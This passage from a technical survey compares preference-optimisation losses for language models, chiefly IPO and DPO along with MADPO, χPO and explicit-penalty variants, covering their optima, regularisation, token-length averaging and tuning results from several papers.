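However, training does not set a language model's margins independently for each prompt. All prompts share the same parameters, so conflicting labels on similar prompts can keep the margins finite. Tang and colleagues argue that real preferences are almost never deterministic, so they expect losses without a finite target margin to behave reasonably well in practice. Their reasoning holds only while the network cannot memorise individual labels, because disagreement among labellers no longer restrains a network that can fit every recorded pair.

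### Why a reward model offers protection

RLHF fits its reward model with the same logistic loss, so it should face the same problem. Azar and colleagues suggest that it is less affected because the reward model underfits. The optimal scores for unanimous data are infinite, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and allows the KL penalty to constrain the policy. If the reward model puts y₁ four points ahead of y₂, the optimal margin is 4/τ, so raising τ brings the policy closer to the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

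The explanation is plausible but untested, since their experiments compare only DPO and IPO. It also suggests early stopping, the usual remedy, which they mention as an additional form of regularisation. On a single pair, stopping DPO when τh reaches 4 gives the same policy as RLHF with a four-point reward gap. The stopped policy therefore depends on τ, although DPO's optimum does not.

It is hard to know when to stop DPO training. By the time τh reaches 5, the gradient on the pair has shrunk to about 1% of its initial size, so the training loss is nearly flat while the margin is still growing. In RLHF, a developer can stop training the reward model when its accuracy on held-out comparisons peaks, and choose τ afterwards. In DPO, how far the policy moves depends on both τ and the length of training.

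### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested these predictions on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses from a few fixed responses and there is no prompt. Each policy had one adjustable logit for each of three responses, y_a, y_b and y_c. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.01, on batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement from a tiny dataset. They repeated every run with ten random seeds, and the results barely varied.

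The first dataset compares each pair of responses once and ranks them completely: y_a beats y_b, y_b beats y_c, and y_a beats y_c. At every τ tested, DPO converged to always answering y_a, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as τ increased. For a uniform reference policy, IPO's exact optimum on these three comparisons is easy to calculate.

| τ | y_a | y_b | y_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.333 | 0.322 |
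| 1 | 0.448 | 0.321 | 0.230 |
| 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |

Part of this restraint comes from the squared loss, which rises again once a margin exceeds the target. No policy can give all three pairs a margin of 1/(2τ), since the margin of y_a over y_c is the sum of the other two. IPO gives each neighbouring pair a margin of 1/(3τ), which puts y_a over y_c at 2/(3τ), above the target. If the loss were flat beyond the target, training would continue until the neighbouring pairs reached 1/(2τ) and y_a led y_c by 1/τ.

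Tang and colleagues repeated this experiment with six losses. With the logistic loss and two others whose slope never reaches zero, the policy converged to always answering y_a. The hinge loss, the squared loss and a squared loss that is flat beyond its target all kept the policy closer to the reference. In this example, a loss whose slope reaches zero is therefore enough to prevent the collapse, and the squared loss adds further regularisation by pulling the policy back when it overshoots the target.

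The second experiment concerns a response that never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drives its probability to zero at every τ, while IPO lowers it gradually as τ falls. They consider this case much more common in real data than a response that beats all others. When there are many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses appear only once or twice and happen to lose. They argue that the policy should stay close to the reference when there is so little evidence about these responses.

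The dataset as printed cannot produce this result. It consists of two comparisons: y_a beats y_b in one, and y_b beats y_a in the other. The third response appears in neither, so neither loss has any gradient on its logit. With a uniform reference policy, the starting policy is already optimal for both methods. The misprint appears in both the November 2023 preprint by Azar and colleagues and the 2024 conference version.

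Adding one comparison in which y_b beats y_c gives the behaviour they describe. DPO's optimum then splits the probability evenly between y_a and y_b and gives y_c nothing, whatever the value of τ. IPO's optimum gives y_c a probability of 0.32 at τ = 10, 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.003 at τ = 0.1.

### A cycle with one lopsided win

The conference version adds an experiment with four responses and a uniform reference policy. Each entry below is the probability that the judge prefers the row response to the column response. The last two columns follow from the IPO formula for a uniform sampler.

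| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Win rate | IPO optimum at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4975 | 0.117 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.3775 | 0.035 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.064 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.6875 | 0.783 |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y₄ beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1, IPO chose y₄, which no other response beats, while DPO chose y₁. They attribute DPO's choice to y₁ beating y₂ 99% of the time.

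IPO's choice follows directly from the win rates, but DPO's is harder to explain. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) confirm that, with enough independent comparisons from a uniform sampler, DPO also ranks responses by average win rate, so it should put y₄ first. DPO's exact optimum at τ = 0.1 gives y₄ more than 99.9% probability.

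The ranking can change if some pairs appear much more often than others. For DPO's optimum to put y₁ first with these probabilities, y₁ and y₂ would have to be paired about 22 times as often as each of the other pairs appears. At that ratio, IPO would still put y₄ narrowly ahead. Azar and colleagues do not say how they sampled the comparisons, so their result shows that the two methods can choose differently, but not that the 99% win alone caused the difference. When both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same sampler and data are plentiful, DPO and IPO raise and lower responses in the same order relative to the reference policy, but by different amounts.

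### The cost of a uniform target

IPO gives every recorded pair the same target, whether the preferred response is clearly better or only slightly better. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that this can be too conservative, particularly on the more informative pairs. In terms of Bradley–Terry scores, IPO trains as if the preferred response always led by half a point, which exaggerates smaller leads and understates larger ones.

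The objection is strongest when each prompt has one pair and one verdict. If several people judge the same pair, training averages their verdicts, so a pair with 80% agreement gets a smaller margin than a unanimous one. With a single verdict, the model can make this adjustment only through what it learns from other prompts.

Several methods set a separate margin for each pair. *AMaPO* (2025) proposes one of them and describes an earlier variant of DPO that uses the difference between two external reward scores as the margin. β-DPO instead adjusts the regularisation strength for each batch according to the batch's average margin. Rho points out that every pair in a batch then shares one strength, which can become negative on difficult batches and would then train the model towards rejected responses.

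Rho's own method, MADPO, first trains a reward model and uses it to estimate the score gap D between the preferred and the rejected response. It then multiplies the DPO loss on the pair by

w = σ(c · D)/σ(D).

The coefficient c is above 1 when the size of the gap D is below a chosen threshold, and below 1 when it is larger. If the reward model contradicts the recorded verdict by more than the threshold, w is set to 1, because the formula could otherwise give a mislabelled pair a very large weight.

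For close pairs, the weights change the optimum from τh = D to τh = c · D. Much of this amplification comes from giving less weight to pairs in which the reward model scores the recorded winner below the loser. With c = 4, a pair has a weight of 1.34 if the reward model scores the recorded winner one point above the loser, and 0.07 if it scores the winner one point below.

The damping of easy pairs is much weaker. For gaps above the threshold, the equation in Rho's proof gives τh = log[σ(c · D)/σ(−D)], which is at most log 2 (about 0.69) below D, so a ten-point gap still has a target of at least 9.3. These optima also assume that verdicts go both ways in the proportions that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If the dataset contains only one verdict on a pair, the logistic loss has no minimum, and multiplying it by a positive weight does not create one. MADPO, like DPO, therefore has no finite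 optimum on these pairs and relies on training ending early. In the experiments, training ended after one pass through the data.

Rho tested MADPO on summarising Reddit posts by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 97,712 human comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judged each of 1,000 test cases twice, with the order of the summaries reversed the second time, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. MADPO's net win rate (wins minus losses) was 65 to 68 percentage points against IPO, 31 to 35 against DPO and 2 to 11 against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature.

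A version that only amplified close pairs beat the untrained model by 80 to 83 points. One that only damped easy pairs beat it by 48 to 52 points, compared with 42 to 45 for plain DPO. Most of the gain therefore came from amplification, as expected from damping's small effect on the optimum.

Rho blames IPO's poor result on uniform regularisation that is too rigid. This is doubtful because the search covered only τ = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, which give IPO targets of 50, 10 and 5. The best setting that Tang and colleagues found for IPO, on much smaller models, gives a target of about 1. The comparison also covers only one model family and one task, and Rho does not claim that the advantage generalises.

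IPO with probabilistic labels already gives each pair its own bounded target. It gives close pairs small margins, whereas MADPO amplifies them. Which approach is better depends on whether close pairs carry subtle but real information or mostly labelling noise. Rho acknowledges that strong amplification risks fitting such noise, but does not include IPO with probabilistic labels in the comparison.

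## What the squared penalty leaves unconstrained

The IPO loss depends on the policy only through the margin on recorded pairs, h = u(y_w) − u(y_l), where u(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Adding the same amount to both log-ratios leaves the loss unchanged. The uniqueness theorem of Azar and colleagues removes this freedom only if the pairs cover every response that π_ref can produce. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of these responses, so a policy can fit every recorded pair and still be far from the reference.

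### A variance in place of a divergence

Tang and colleagues examined how a loss on recorded pairs keeps a policy near the reference at all. For small margins, every smooth loss f(τh) in the convex family described earlier, which they call generalised preference optimisation, has the expansion

average of f(τh) ≈ f(0) + τ · f′(0) · (average of h) + ½ · τ² · f″(0) · (average of h²).

Since f′(0) is negative, the first-order term rewards wider margins between preferred and rejected responses. The second-order term penalises any change in their relative odds. For IPO the expansion is exact because the loss is quadratic in h.

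If both responses are independent draws from the sampler μ, the penalty in this expansion, the average of ½h², equals the variance of u(y) over responses from μ, whereas the KL divergence is the mean of u(y) over responses from π. When μ is the reference policy and π is close to it, the variance is about twice the divergence, so limiting either one also limits the other.

For large policy changes, the squared penalty no longer tracks the KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy is also the sampler, and it assigns 49.95% probability to each of y₁ and y₂ and 0.1% to y₃. One trained policy moves y₁ to about 64% and y₂ to about 36%. Another raises y₃ to 90% and splits the rest evenly between y₁ and y₂. Both have a squared penalty of about 0.083, but their KL divergences are 0.04 and 5.9. The sampler almost never draws y₃, so its huge log-ratio adds little to the penalty.

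Tang and colleagues also show that the gradient of the squared penalty is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence if the pairs come from the current policy and the sampling distribution is held fixed during differentiation. This is one argument for drawing fresh pairs during training.

With any other sampler, reducing one penalty need not reduce the other. Tang and colleagues give an example with distributions over a line. The reference is a mixture of three bell curves, the sampler is a mixture of three narrower ones, and the trained policy can only be the reference shifted left or right. Both penalties are zero when the shift is zero, but the squared penalty also has local minima at shifts far from zero. The convexity result for IPO does not exclude this, because it assumes a separate logit for every response.

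Tang and colleagues then tracked the KL divergence and the squared penalty while training 700-million-parameter models to summarise text. With strong regularisation, the two rose together. With weak regularisation, the squared penalty grew quickly and became a poor guide to the divergence. In the region where they were correlated, the divergence ran from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3. Both ranges are about hundredfold, although Tang and colleagues describe the divergence as varying more drastically. The divergence was about ten times the penalty, instead of half of it, which suggests that the policies moved further from the reference policy on their own summaries than on the recorded ones.

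In a second experiment, an 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the training pairs and later judged the trained policies. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate against a fixed opponent first rose and then fell. All six losses reached their peak win rate at a similar divergence. At large τ the squared loss kept the divergence smaller than most of the others, but at small τ the losses differed little. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) likewise found consistent over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. IPO's finite target keeps the margins on recorded pairs from growing without limit, but the win rate can still fall as the divergence grows.

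### When both responses become less likely

Suppose τ = 0.5, so the target margin is 1, and the data contain one preference pair for a prompt. The reference policy can also produce a good answer y₃ and a harmful answer y₄, neither of which is in the data. Policies A, B and C below all have zero IPO loss.

| Policy | y_w | y_l | y₃ | y₄ | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.590 | 0.010 | 0 |
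| A | 0.292 | 0.108 | 0.590 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.922 | 0.010 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.900 | 3.84 |

In B and C, the preferred response has lost three quarters of its probability, and in C nearly all of that lost probability has gone to the harmful answer.

Gradient descent on this pair would not reach B or C if every response had its own logit. Each update would raise the logit of y_w and lower that of y_l by the same amount, which always makes y_w more likely. But in a language model, all responses share parameters. Consider a policy with a single parameter θ, where π(y) is proportional to exp(θ · φ(y)) and φ measures length. Let φ be 0 for the rejected response, 1 for the preferred one and 3 for a response absent from the data, and let the reference policy be uniform. The margin on the pair is then θ, so training sets θ = 1. The preferred response falls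 from 33% to 11%, the rejected one falls to 4%, and the unseen response rises to 84%.

If the judge would rank that unseen response last, the IPO objective, win rate minus the KL penalty, favours a negative θ, while the loss that Azar and colleagues derived from it favours a positive one. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a related result for DPO. When something such as early stopping, weight decay or limited capacity restricts the policies that training can reach, minimising the DPO loss and maximising the RLHF objective can lead to different policies. In a three-response simulation, the distance between the two policies grew as they strengthened a weight-decay penalty. They expect a similar effect for IPO, because its derivation also assumes an unrestricted policy.

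Falling probabilities also occur in practice. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* cites several reports of DPO lowering the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, and points out that the lost probability must go to text outside the dataset, some of it possibly undesirable. The fall alone is not a sign of failure, since Policy B lowers the probability of both recorded responses in favour of a good answer. Simply pushing probabilities up is not safe either. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) identifies over-optimised likelihood as a problem in both DPO and IPO.

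### When the rejected response stays ahead

A policy can have zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* gives the exact condition. Let c = log[π_ref(y_l)/π_ref(y_w)] be the reference policy's log-odds in favour of the rejected response. At zero loss, the trained policy's log-odds in favour of the preferred response are 1/(2τ) − c, so the order is wrong whenever c exceeds 1/(2τ). When c is less than 1/(2τ), any loss below (1/(2τ) − c)² guarantees the right order.

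If the reference policy makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, then c = 4.6, and reversing the order requires a τ below 0.109. With τ that small, the loss also targets a more than hundredfold shift in the odds on every other pair.

Differences in length can create far larger gaps. If the preferred response has 50 more tokens, and the reference gives each extra token a probability of about 37%, then c is about 50 and only a τ below 0.01 reverses the order. A wrong order does not prove bad behaviour, because there are many ways to write a good long answer and each particular wording is improbable. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

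The same paper measured how often 14 open models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. On test pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, the rate was about 46%, or 49% to 53% after adjusting for length. At its lowest validation loss, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that its reference model ranked wrongly. The paper attributes this to DPO training ending far from the optimum. For IPO, the condition above applies even at the optimum, but the paper includes no IPO training runs to show how often it matters.

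Ranking more pairs correctly would not necessarily raise the win rate. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the model's weights moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept declining, but the win rate fell.

### Does IPO damage a policy that is already good?

Hu and colleagues make a further objection, which *Explicit Preference Optimization* develops with a formal proof. If a reference policy is ideal on some prompts and poor on others, training should improve it where it is poor and leave it unchanged where it is ideal. According to their theorem, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can do both.

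The proof needs a definition of "ideal". *Explicit Preference Optimization* uses the policy whose probabilities match the judge's preferences proportionally:

p(y ≻ y') = π(y) / [π(y) + π(y')].

If the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ 80% of the time, the ideal policy answers y₁ four times as often as y₂. Suppose two prompts each have a single pair of responses and this same preference probability, but the reference policy already has the ideal ratio on only one of them. The loss depends on the policy only through a margin relative to the reference, so it is minimised at the same margin on both prompts. If that margin is non-zero, minimising the loss moves the policy away from the ideal ratio on the prompt where the reference already had it.

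For example, suppose the judge prefers y₁ 80% of the time on both prompts and τ = 0.216, so IPO multiplies the odds of y₁ by four. On the prompt where the reference policy chose y₁ half the time, the trained policy chooses it 80% of the time, as the definition requires. On the prompt where the reference policy already chose y₁ 80% of the time, the trained policy chooses it 94% of the time.

The theorem holds, but it doesn't imply that the responses get worse. The judge prefers the 94% policy to the 80% policy in 54% of comparisons. More generally, IPO's exact optimum has at least as high a win rate against the sampler as the reference policy does on every prompt. The reference policy's KL penalty is zero, so its objective value equals its win rate. The optimum's objective value must be at least as high after the penalty is subtracted, so its win rate exceeds the reference's by at least τ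 times its divergence from the reference.

The objection therefore applies only if the policy is meant to reproduce the judge's proportions. Hu and colleagues' 2024 paper also gives a looser definition of an ideal policy, which only has to make the more-preferred response more likely. IPO meets this definition on a single pair with accurate preference probabilities, because its margin has the same sign as the preference.

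Hu and colleagues' second complaint is about how IPO's optimum changes with τ. At large τ, the optimum approaches the reference. At small τ, it puts all its probability on the response with the highest win rate, while Hu and colleagues would like it to approach the proportional policy. They prove that no loss in the family can do this, because a finite margin leaves the optimum dependent on the reference and an infinite margin eliminates one of the two responses. This is a problem for a developer who wants varied answers, though not for one who wants only the response most likely to win. Even if a judge is nearly indifferent between two good responses, weak enough regularisation removes one of them.

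Noisy data can do more obvious damage. The judge in the example favours y₂ one time in five. If a prompt's only recorded verdict is for y₂, fitting it exactly at τ = 0.216 would lower the probability of y₁ from 80% to 28%. Only what the network learns from other prompts can then preserve the reference policy's good behaviour.

### Explicit penalties and added likelihood terms

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to penalise departures from the reference separately, instead of building the reference into the margin. Their loss, which *Explicit Preference Optimization* adopts as one of two versions, is

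average of log[1 + π(y_l)/π(y_w)] over recorded pairs − τ · (average of log π(y) over y from π_ref).

The proportional policy minimises the first term of the loss if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reference policy minimises the second. On a prompt where the two policies coincide, that shared policy minimises the whole loss at every τ, so training preserves it. Where they differ, the optimum moves from the proportional policy towards the reference as τ grows from zero. Both results assume that the policy is flexible enough to reach the optimum and that there are enough verdicts to determine the true preference probabilities.

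The second term also helps with responses absent from the pairs, because it needs only unlabelled samples from the reference. Up to a constant, it is the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which mainly penalises making the reference's usual responses less likely. It penalises a rare response becoming common less than the ordinary divergence does. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 10% adds about 0.11 to the reversed divergence and 1.06 to the ordinary one. The reversed divergence would still increase by about 0.11 if the response had started at one in a billion.

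The other version is a regression that fits the policy's preference probability, π(y_w)/[π(y_w) + π(y_l)], to a weighted average of the reference's preference probability and the recorded verdict. With Bradley–Terry preferences it has the same two guarantees, but it contains no term for other responses, so policies A, B and C in the table above would all have the same loss because the ratio of y_w to y_l is the same in each. Its protection of good prompts also holds only on average over verdicts. With a weight of 0.2 on the reference, a single mistaken verdict in the 80% example would set a target of 16% for y₁.

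*Explicit Preference Optimization* compared the regression version with other methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with its own. The regression and DPO both had win rates of 14.6%, and IPO had 11.2%. After an adjustment for response length, the rates were 20.3% for the regression, 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. The regression outperformed DPO only after this adjustment, and the comparison does not show that preservation caused the gain.

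Other researchers add a likelihood term to the DPO loss to raise the probability of responses from the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, note that the existing guarantees for this approach require a convex set of policies, meaning that any average of two available policies must also be available. Language models with a fixed architecture do not meet this requirement. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, the added term does not provide the intended protection against poor data coverage.

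### Chi-squared regularisation

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty, even when an algorithm applies it exactly. Their alternative adds the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over y from π_ref.

The chi-squared penalty squares the probability ratio rather than its logarithm, so it grows very quickly when a rare response becomes common. A response whose probability rises from one in a million to 10% adds about 5,000 to the penalty.

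To turn this into a training loss, they repeat the derivation of DPO for an objective that subtracts both τ · χ² and τ · KL from the expected reward. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation needs, since chi-squared regularisation alone can remove responses entirely. For the optimal policy, the reward equals τ · φ(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, where

φ(z) = z + log z.

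The resulting method, χPO, replaces DPO's log z with φ(z) and clips very large margins.

If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/τ, compared with exp(R/τ) under KL regularisation alone. For R = 1 and τ = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

The main theorem bounds how much data χPO needs to come within ε of a given comparison policy's expected reward. The number of recorded pairs needed is proportional to the comparison policy's coverage coefficient divided by ε². This coefficient is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses, which equals 1 + 2χ², and it is high when the policy relies on responses that the reference rarely produces. In earlier analyses of DPO, the amount of data needed depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even when the comparison policy is well covered.

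This guarantee requires that the preferences follow Bradley–Terry, that the pairs come from the reference policy, and that the model can represent the optimum. The error bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), which Huang and colleagues regard as intrinsic to Bradley–Terry. The best τ depends on a coverage value that the developer doesn't know.

χPO's loss, like IPO's, contains only recorded pairs. It does respond when both probabilities in a pair fall together: from policy A to policy B, the difference in φ shrinks from 1.92 to 1.16, while h stays at 1. But for a given pair it cannot distinguish B from C, which differ only in the unseen responses. The theorem excludes extreme cases like C through another assumption, a limit on the differences in τ · φ between any two responses. For C at τ = 0.5, the largest difference, between y₄ and y₃, is about 49, against 3.7 with the logarithm alone.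 In practice, χPO's clip acts only on the recorded pairs.

The guarantee does not carry over to general preferences, the setting for which Azar and colleagues designed IPO. The aim there is an approximate equilibrium between competing policies, and Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of one comparison policy is no longer enough. They obtain a guarantee for an iterative self-play version of χPO under a stronger coverage condition. *SquareχPO* (2025), which builds on χPO to handle private and corrupted labels, notes that χPO's extension to general preferences limits how much an opponent can gain by playing its best response.

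## Training language models on a fixed dataset

A developer who trains with IPO on recorded preferences must decide how to combine token probabilities and how far to let the policy move from the reference model. In the most carefully tuned experiments, these decisions matter more than the choice between IPO and DPO.

### Computing the loss for one batch

For each pair, the developer runs the current policy over both responses and adds up the log-probabilities of the response tokens, leaving out the prompt. The reference policy does the same. Its values never change, so the software can compute them once before training and then remove the reference model from memory. One pair might give these numbers:

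| Response | Current policy | Reference policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, 50 tokens | −60 | −62 | 2 |
| Rejected, 100 tokens | −118 | −117 | −1 |

The margin h is 2 − (−1) = 3. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the loss is (3 − 5)² = 4 and its gradient is −4 · ∇[log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)]. A gradient descent step on this pair therefore widens the margin. Another pair in the batch with a margin of 7 would have the same loss, but its derivative with respect to the margin would be +4, so a step on that pair would narrow its margin. The update uses the average gradient over the batch.

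TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, offers IPO as an option in its DPO trainer, so switching between the two takes one setting. According to the current documentation, *DPO Trainer*, the library's "beta" corresponds to τ in the IPO paper and defaults to 0.1. The trainer makes three passes through the data by default. A sample IPO configuration in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also sets τ to 0.1 but makes one pass.

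### Summing or averaging over tokens

The derivation by Azar and colleagues uses summed log-probabilities, but some implementations divide each sum by the number of tokens. In the example above, the margin then becomes 2/50 + 1/100 = 0.05, while the target remains 5.

That target is now very hard to reach. The reference policy gives the preferred response an average log-probability of −1.24 per token. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so this response can add at most 1.24 to the margin. The other 3.76 must come from the rejected response, whose tokens would have to become about 43 times less likely on average.

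When both responses have n tokens, averaging with strength τ sets the same target as summing with strength τ/n. For 200-token responses, τ = 0.1 with averaging is equivalent to τ = 0.0005 with summing. A value of τ copied from a paper that uses the other convention can therefore be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

The choice between summing and averaging over tokens also determines how response length affects training. Suppose the two responses contribute equally to a summed margin of 5. The preferred response's tokens become about 3% more likely on average if it has 100 tokens, and 28% more likely if it has ten. Summing therefore requires larger changes per token in short responses. Averaging requires the same change per token at every length, so the total change grows with length.

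Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024), in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, derived the averaged loss from a modified training problem. They wanted to be consistent with supervised fine-tuning, which averages its loss over tokens. They replaced each response's probability under the reference policy with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and rescaled the results to sum to one. They then found the optimal policy for this modified reference and reversed the transformation. This gave the usual family of pairwise losses, with average log-probabilities in place of sums.

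For IPO, the optimum of the averaged loss can be written as

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(|y| · [p(y ≻ μ)/τ − c]),

where |y| is the number of tokens and c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Length multiplies the whole exponent. If the bracket equals 0.01, a 20-token response becomes 22% more likely, and a 200-token response becomes 7.4 times as likely. If it equals −0.01, the long response loses far more than the short one. The averaged loss treats lengths evenly, but the policy it produces does not, and that policy no longer maximises the win rate minus τ times the KL divergence. In their experiments, Grinsztajn and colleagues observed a trade-off between the length of responses and their scores.

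*The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024) argues that response length may go along with useful information when the aim of training is helpfulness, but is probably a spurious signal when the aim is to prevent harm.

Hugging Face's TRL library has changed how its IPO loss handles response length. An early version of the library's *DPO Trainer* offered only the logistic and hinge losses. When Hugging Face added IPO, the code summed the log-probabilities of the tokens in each response. In January 2024 the company published a comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO, a method that learns from individual responses marked good or bad. After consulting the researchers who introduced IPO, it concluded that the code should average the log-probabilities instead, and repeated the experiments. IPO then performed about as well as DPO and better than KTO on paired data.

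Later, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* stated that IPO averages log-probabilities "as per the paper", whereas DPO sums them. It also described τ as the reciprocal of the target gap, but τ is half that reciprocal, so a τ of 0.1 gives a gap of 5, not 10. The current documentation does not specify whether IPO sums or averages, so developers reusing a published τ have to check the code.

### DPO and IPO with equal tuning

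Summing also works if τ is small enough. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, including the summed form of IPO. It tested at least six values of τ each for DPO and IPO, with three or four learning rates per value. The τ values for IPO ranged from 0.0005 to 0.2.

They trained Llama models on 73,396 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and on 61,135 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. They also trained Qwen2.5 models on 52,864 pairs of worked solutions to math problems. The table gives the best result for each method, with the selected τ in brackets.

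| Model and task | Before preference training | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 91.2% (0.05) | 91.4% (0.005) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instructions | 5.0% | 11.4% (0.01) | 11.2% (0.001) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 10.3% | 26.8% (0.003) | 28.2% (0.001) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 22.2% | 30.2% (0.1) | 30.0% (0.05) |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 24.0% | 32.8% (0.05) | 32.3% (0.005) |

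The summary scores are win rates against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. The instruction scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The mathematics scores are average success rates on six benchmarks with checkable answers, so they do not depend on a judge's preferences.

None of these results shows a clear difference between DPO and IPO. The largest gap, 1.4 points on the 8B model, could easily be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. IPO's second- and third-best settings on that model averaged 26.5%, so choosing slightly worse settings lowers the score more than choosing the other method does. On a Mistral 7B model, IPO had the highest length-adjusted win rate of all eight methods.

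Earlier comparisons often favoured DPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization*, for example, reported DPO scoring about three points higher than IPO on an 8B Llama 3 model. Both methods scored at least ten points higher in experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues. Differences in models and data may explain part of that increase, but a three-point gap is weak evidence that one method is better when the rest of the set-up can change both scores by ten points or more.

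The new results also bear on Rho's finding that IPO performed far worse than DPO on Reddit summaries. On a similar task, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that τ = 0.005 was best for IPO, below the lowest value Rho tried. If Rho's code also summed log-probabilities, Rho may have missed the best settings by trying values that were too large, whereas Tang and colleagues' experiments had suggested that they were too small. The best τ evidently depends on the learning rate, the length of training and the model, so the best value in one experiment is a poor guide to the best value in another.

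### What very small values of τ imply

At τ = 0.001, the best setting for the 8B model, IPO's target is a margin of 500. Training lasted one pass, or about 480 updates, and few pairs probably came close to that target. Far below the target, the squared loss is almost a straight line. When a pair's margin has grown to 50, the derivative of its loss is still 90% of its initial value. Under DPO at its best setting, τ = 0.003, the derivative at the same margin is about 93% of its initial value.

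At such settings, IPO and DPO give nearly the same relative weight to every pair, which may explain why their scores are so similar. The similar weighting also means that IPO's finite target probably does little to restrain the policy. Most of the restraint then comes from the small learning rate and from stopping after one pass over the data, as it does for DPO.

The main practical argument for IPO remains largely untested. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends IPO for noisy labels and for training that makes several passes over the data, because DPO degrades after the first pass. The theory gives some reason to expect this, since repeated exposure lets a network memorise individual labels. But the guide presents no experiment, and Gorbatovski and colleagues trained their preference models for one pass in their main comparison. A fair test would tune IPO and DPO separately for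 each number of passes.

### Losses that fix each response separately

After tuning, performance still differed between two groups of methods. Four of the eight methods, including DPO and IPO, have losses that depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. The other four set separate goals for the preferred and the rejected response. On the 8B model, the first group's length-adjusted win rate was 5.1 points higher on average, the largest advantage for any of the 70 possible groups of four. On the 3B model, the advantage was only 0.5 points. In mathematics, it was clear at 14B but not at 7B.

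IPO allows both log-ratios to shift together, so the probability of both responses can fall. Cal-DPO prevents this shift by adding two squared terms to a logistic loss, one pulling the preferred response's log-ratio towards 1/(2τ) and the other pulling the rejected response's towards −1/(2τ). Preventing the shift on recorded pairs did not improve the model's answers in this experiment, where Cal-DPO scored 23.2% on the 8B model, five points below IPO.

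Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that separate goals waste some of the model's capacity. Responses to one prompt may have higher scores on average than responses to another. This doesn't affect a loss based on differences, but a loss with separate goals also trains the model to correct for it. They tested the idea on small artificial networks by adding a constant to all scores for half of the prompts. Separate goals reduced accuracy in networks of intermediate size, but the gap disappeared in larger ones. The results on the 8B model fit this explanation, although nobody has shown directly that wasted capacity caused them.

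The amount of supervised fine-tuning before preference training also affected the results. With 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data, DPO and IPO outperformed the other methods. With about 10%, all methods reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with the full dataset.

### Over-optimisation curves

A single best score doesn't show how performance changes when training goes too far. In 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven regularisation strengths. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset for 256 posts.

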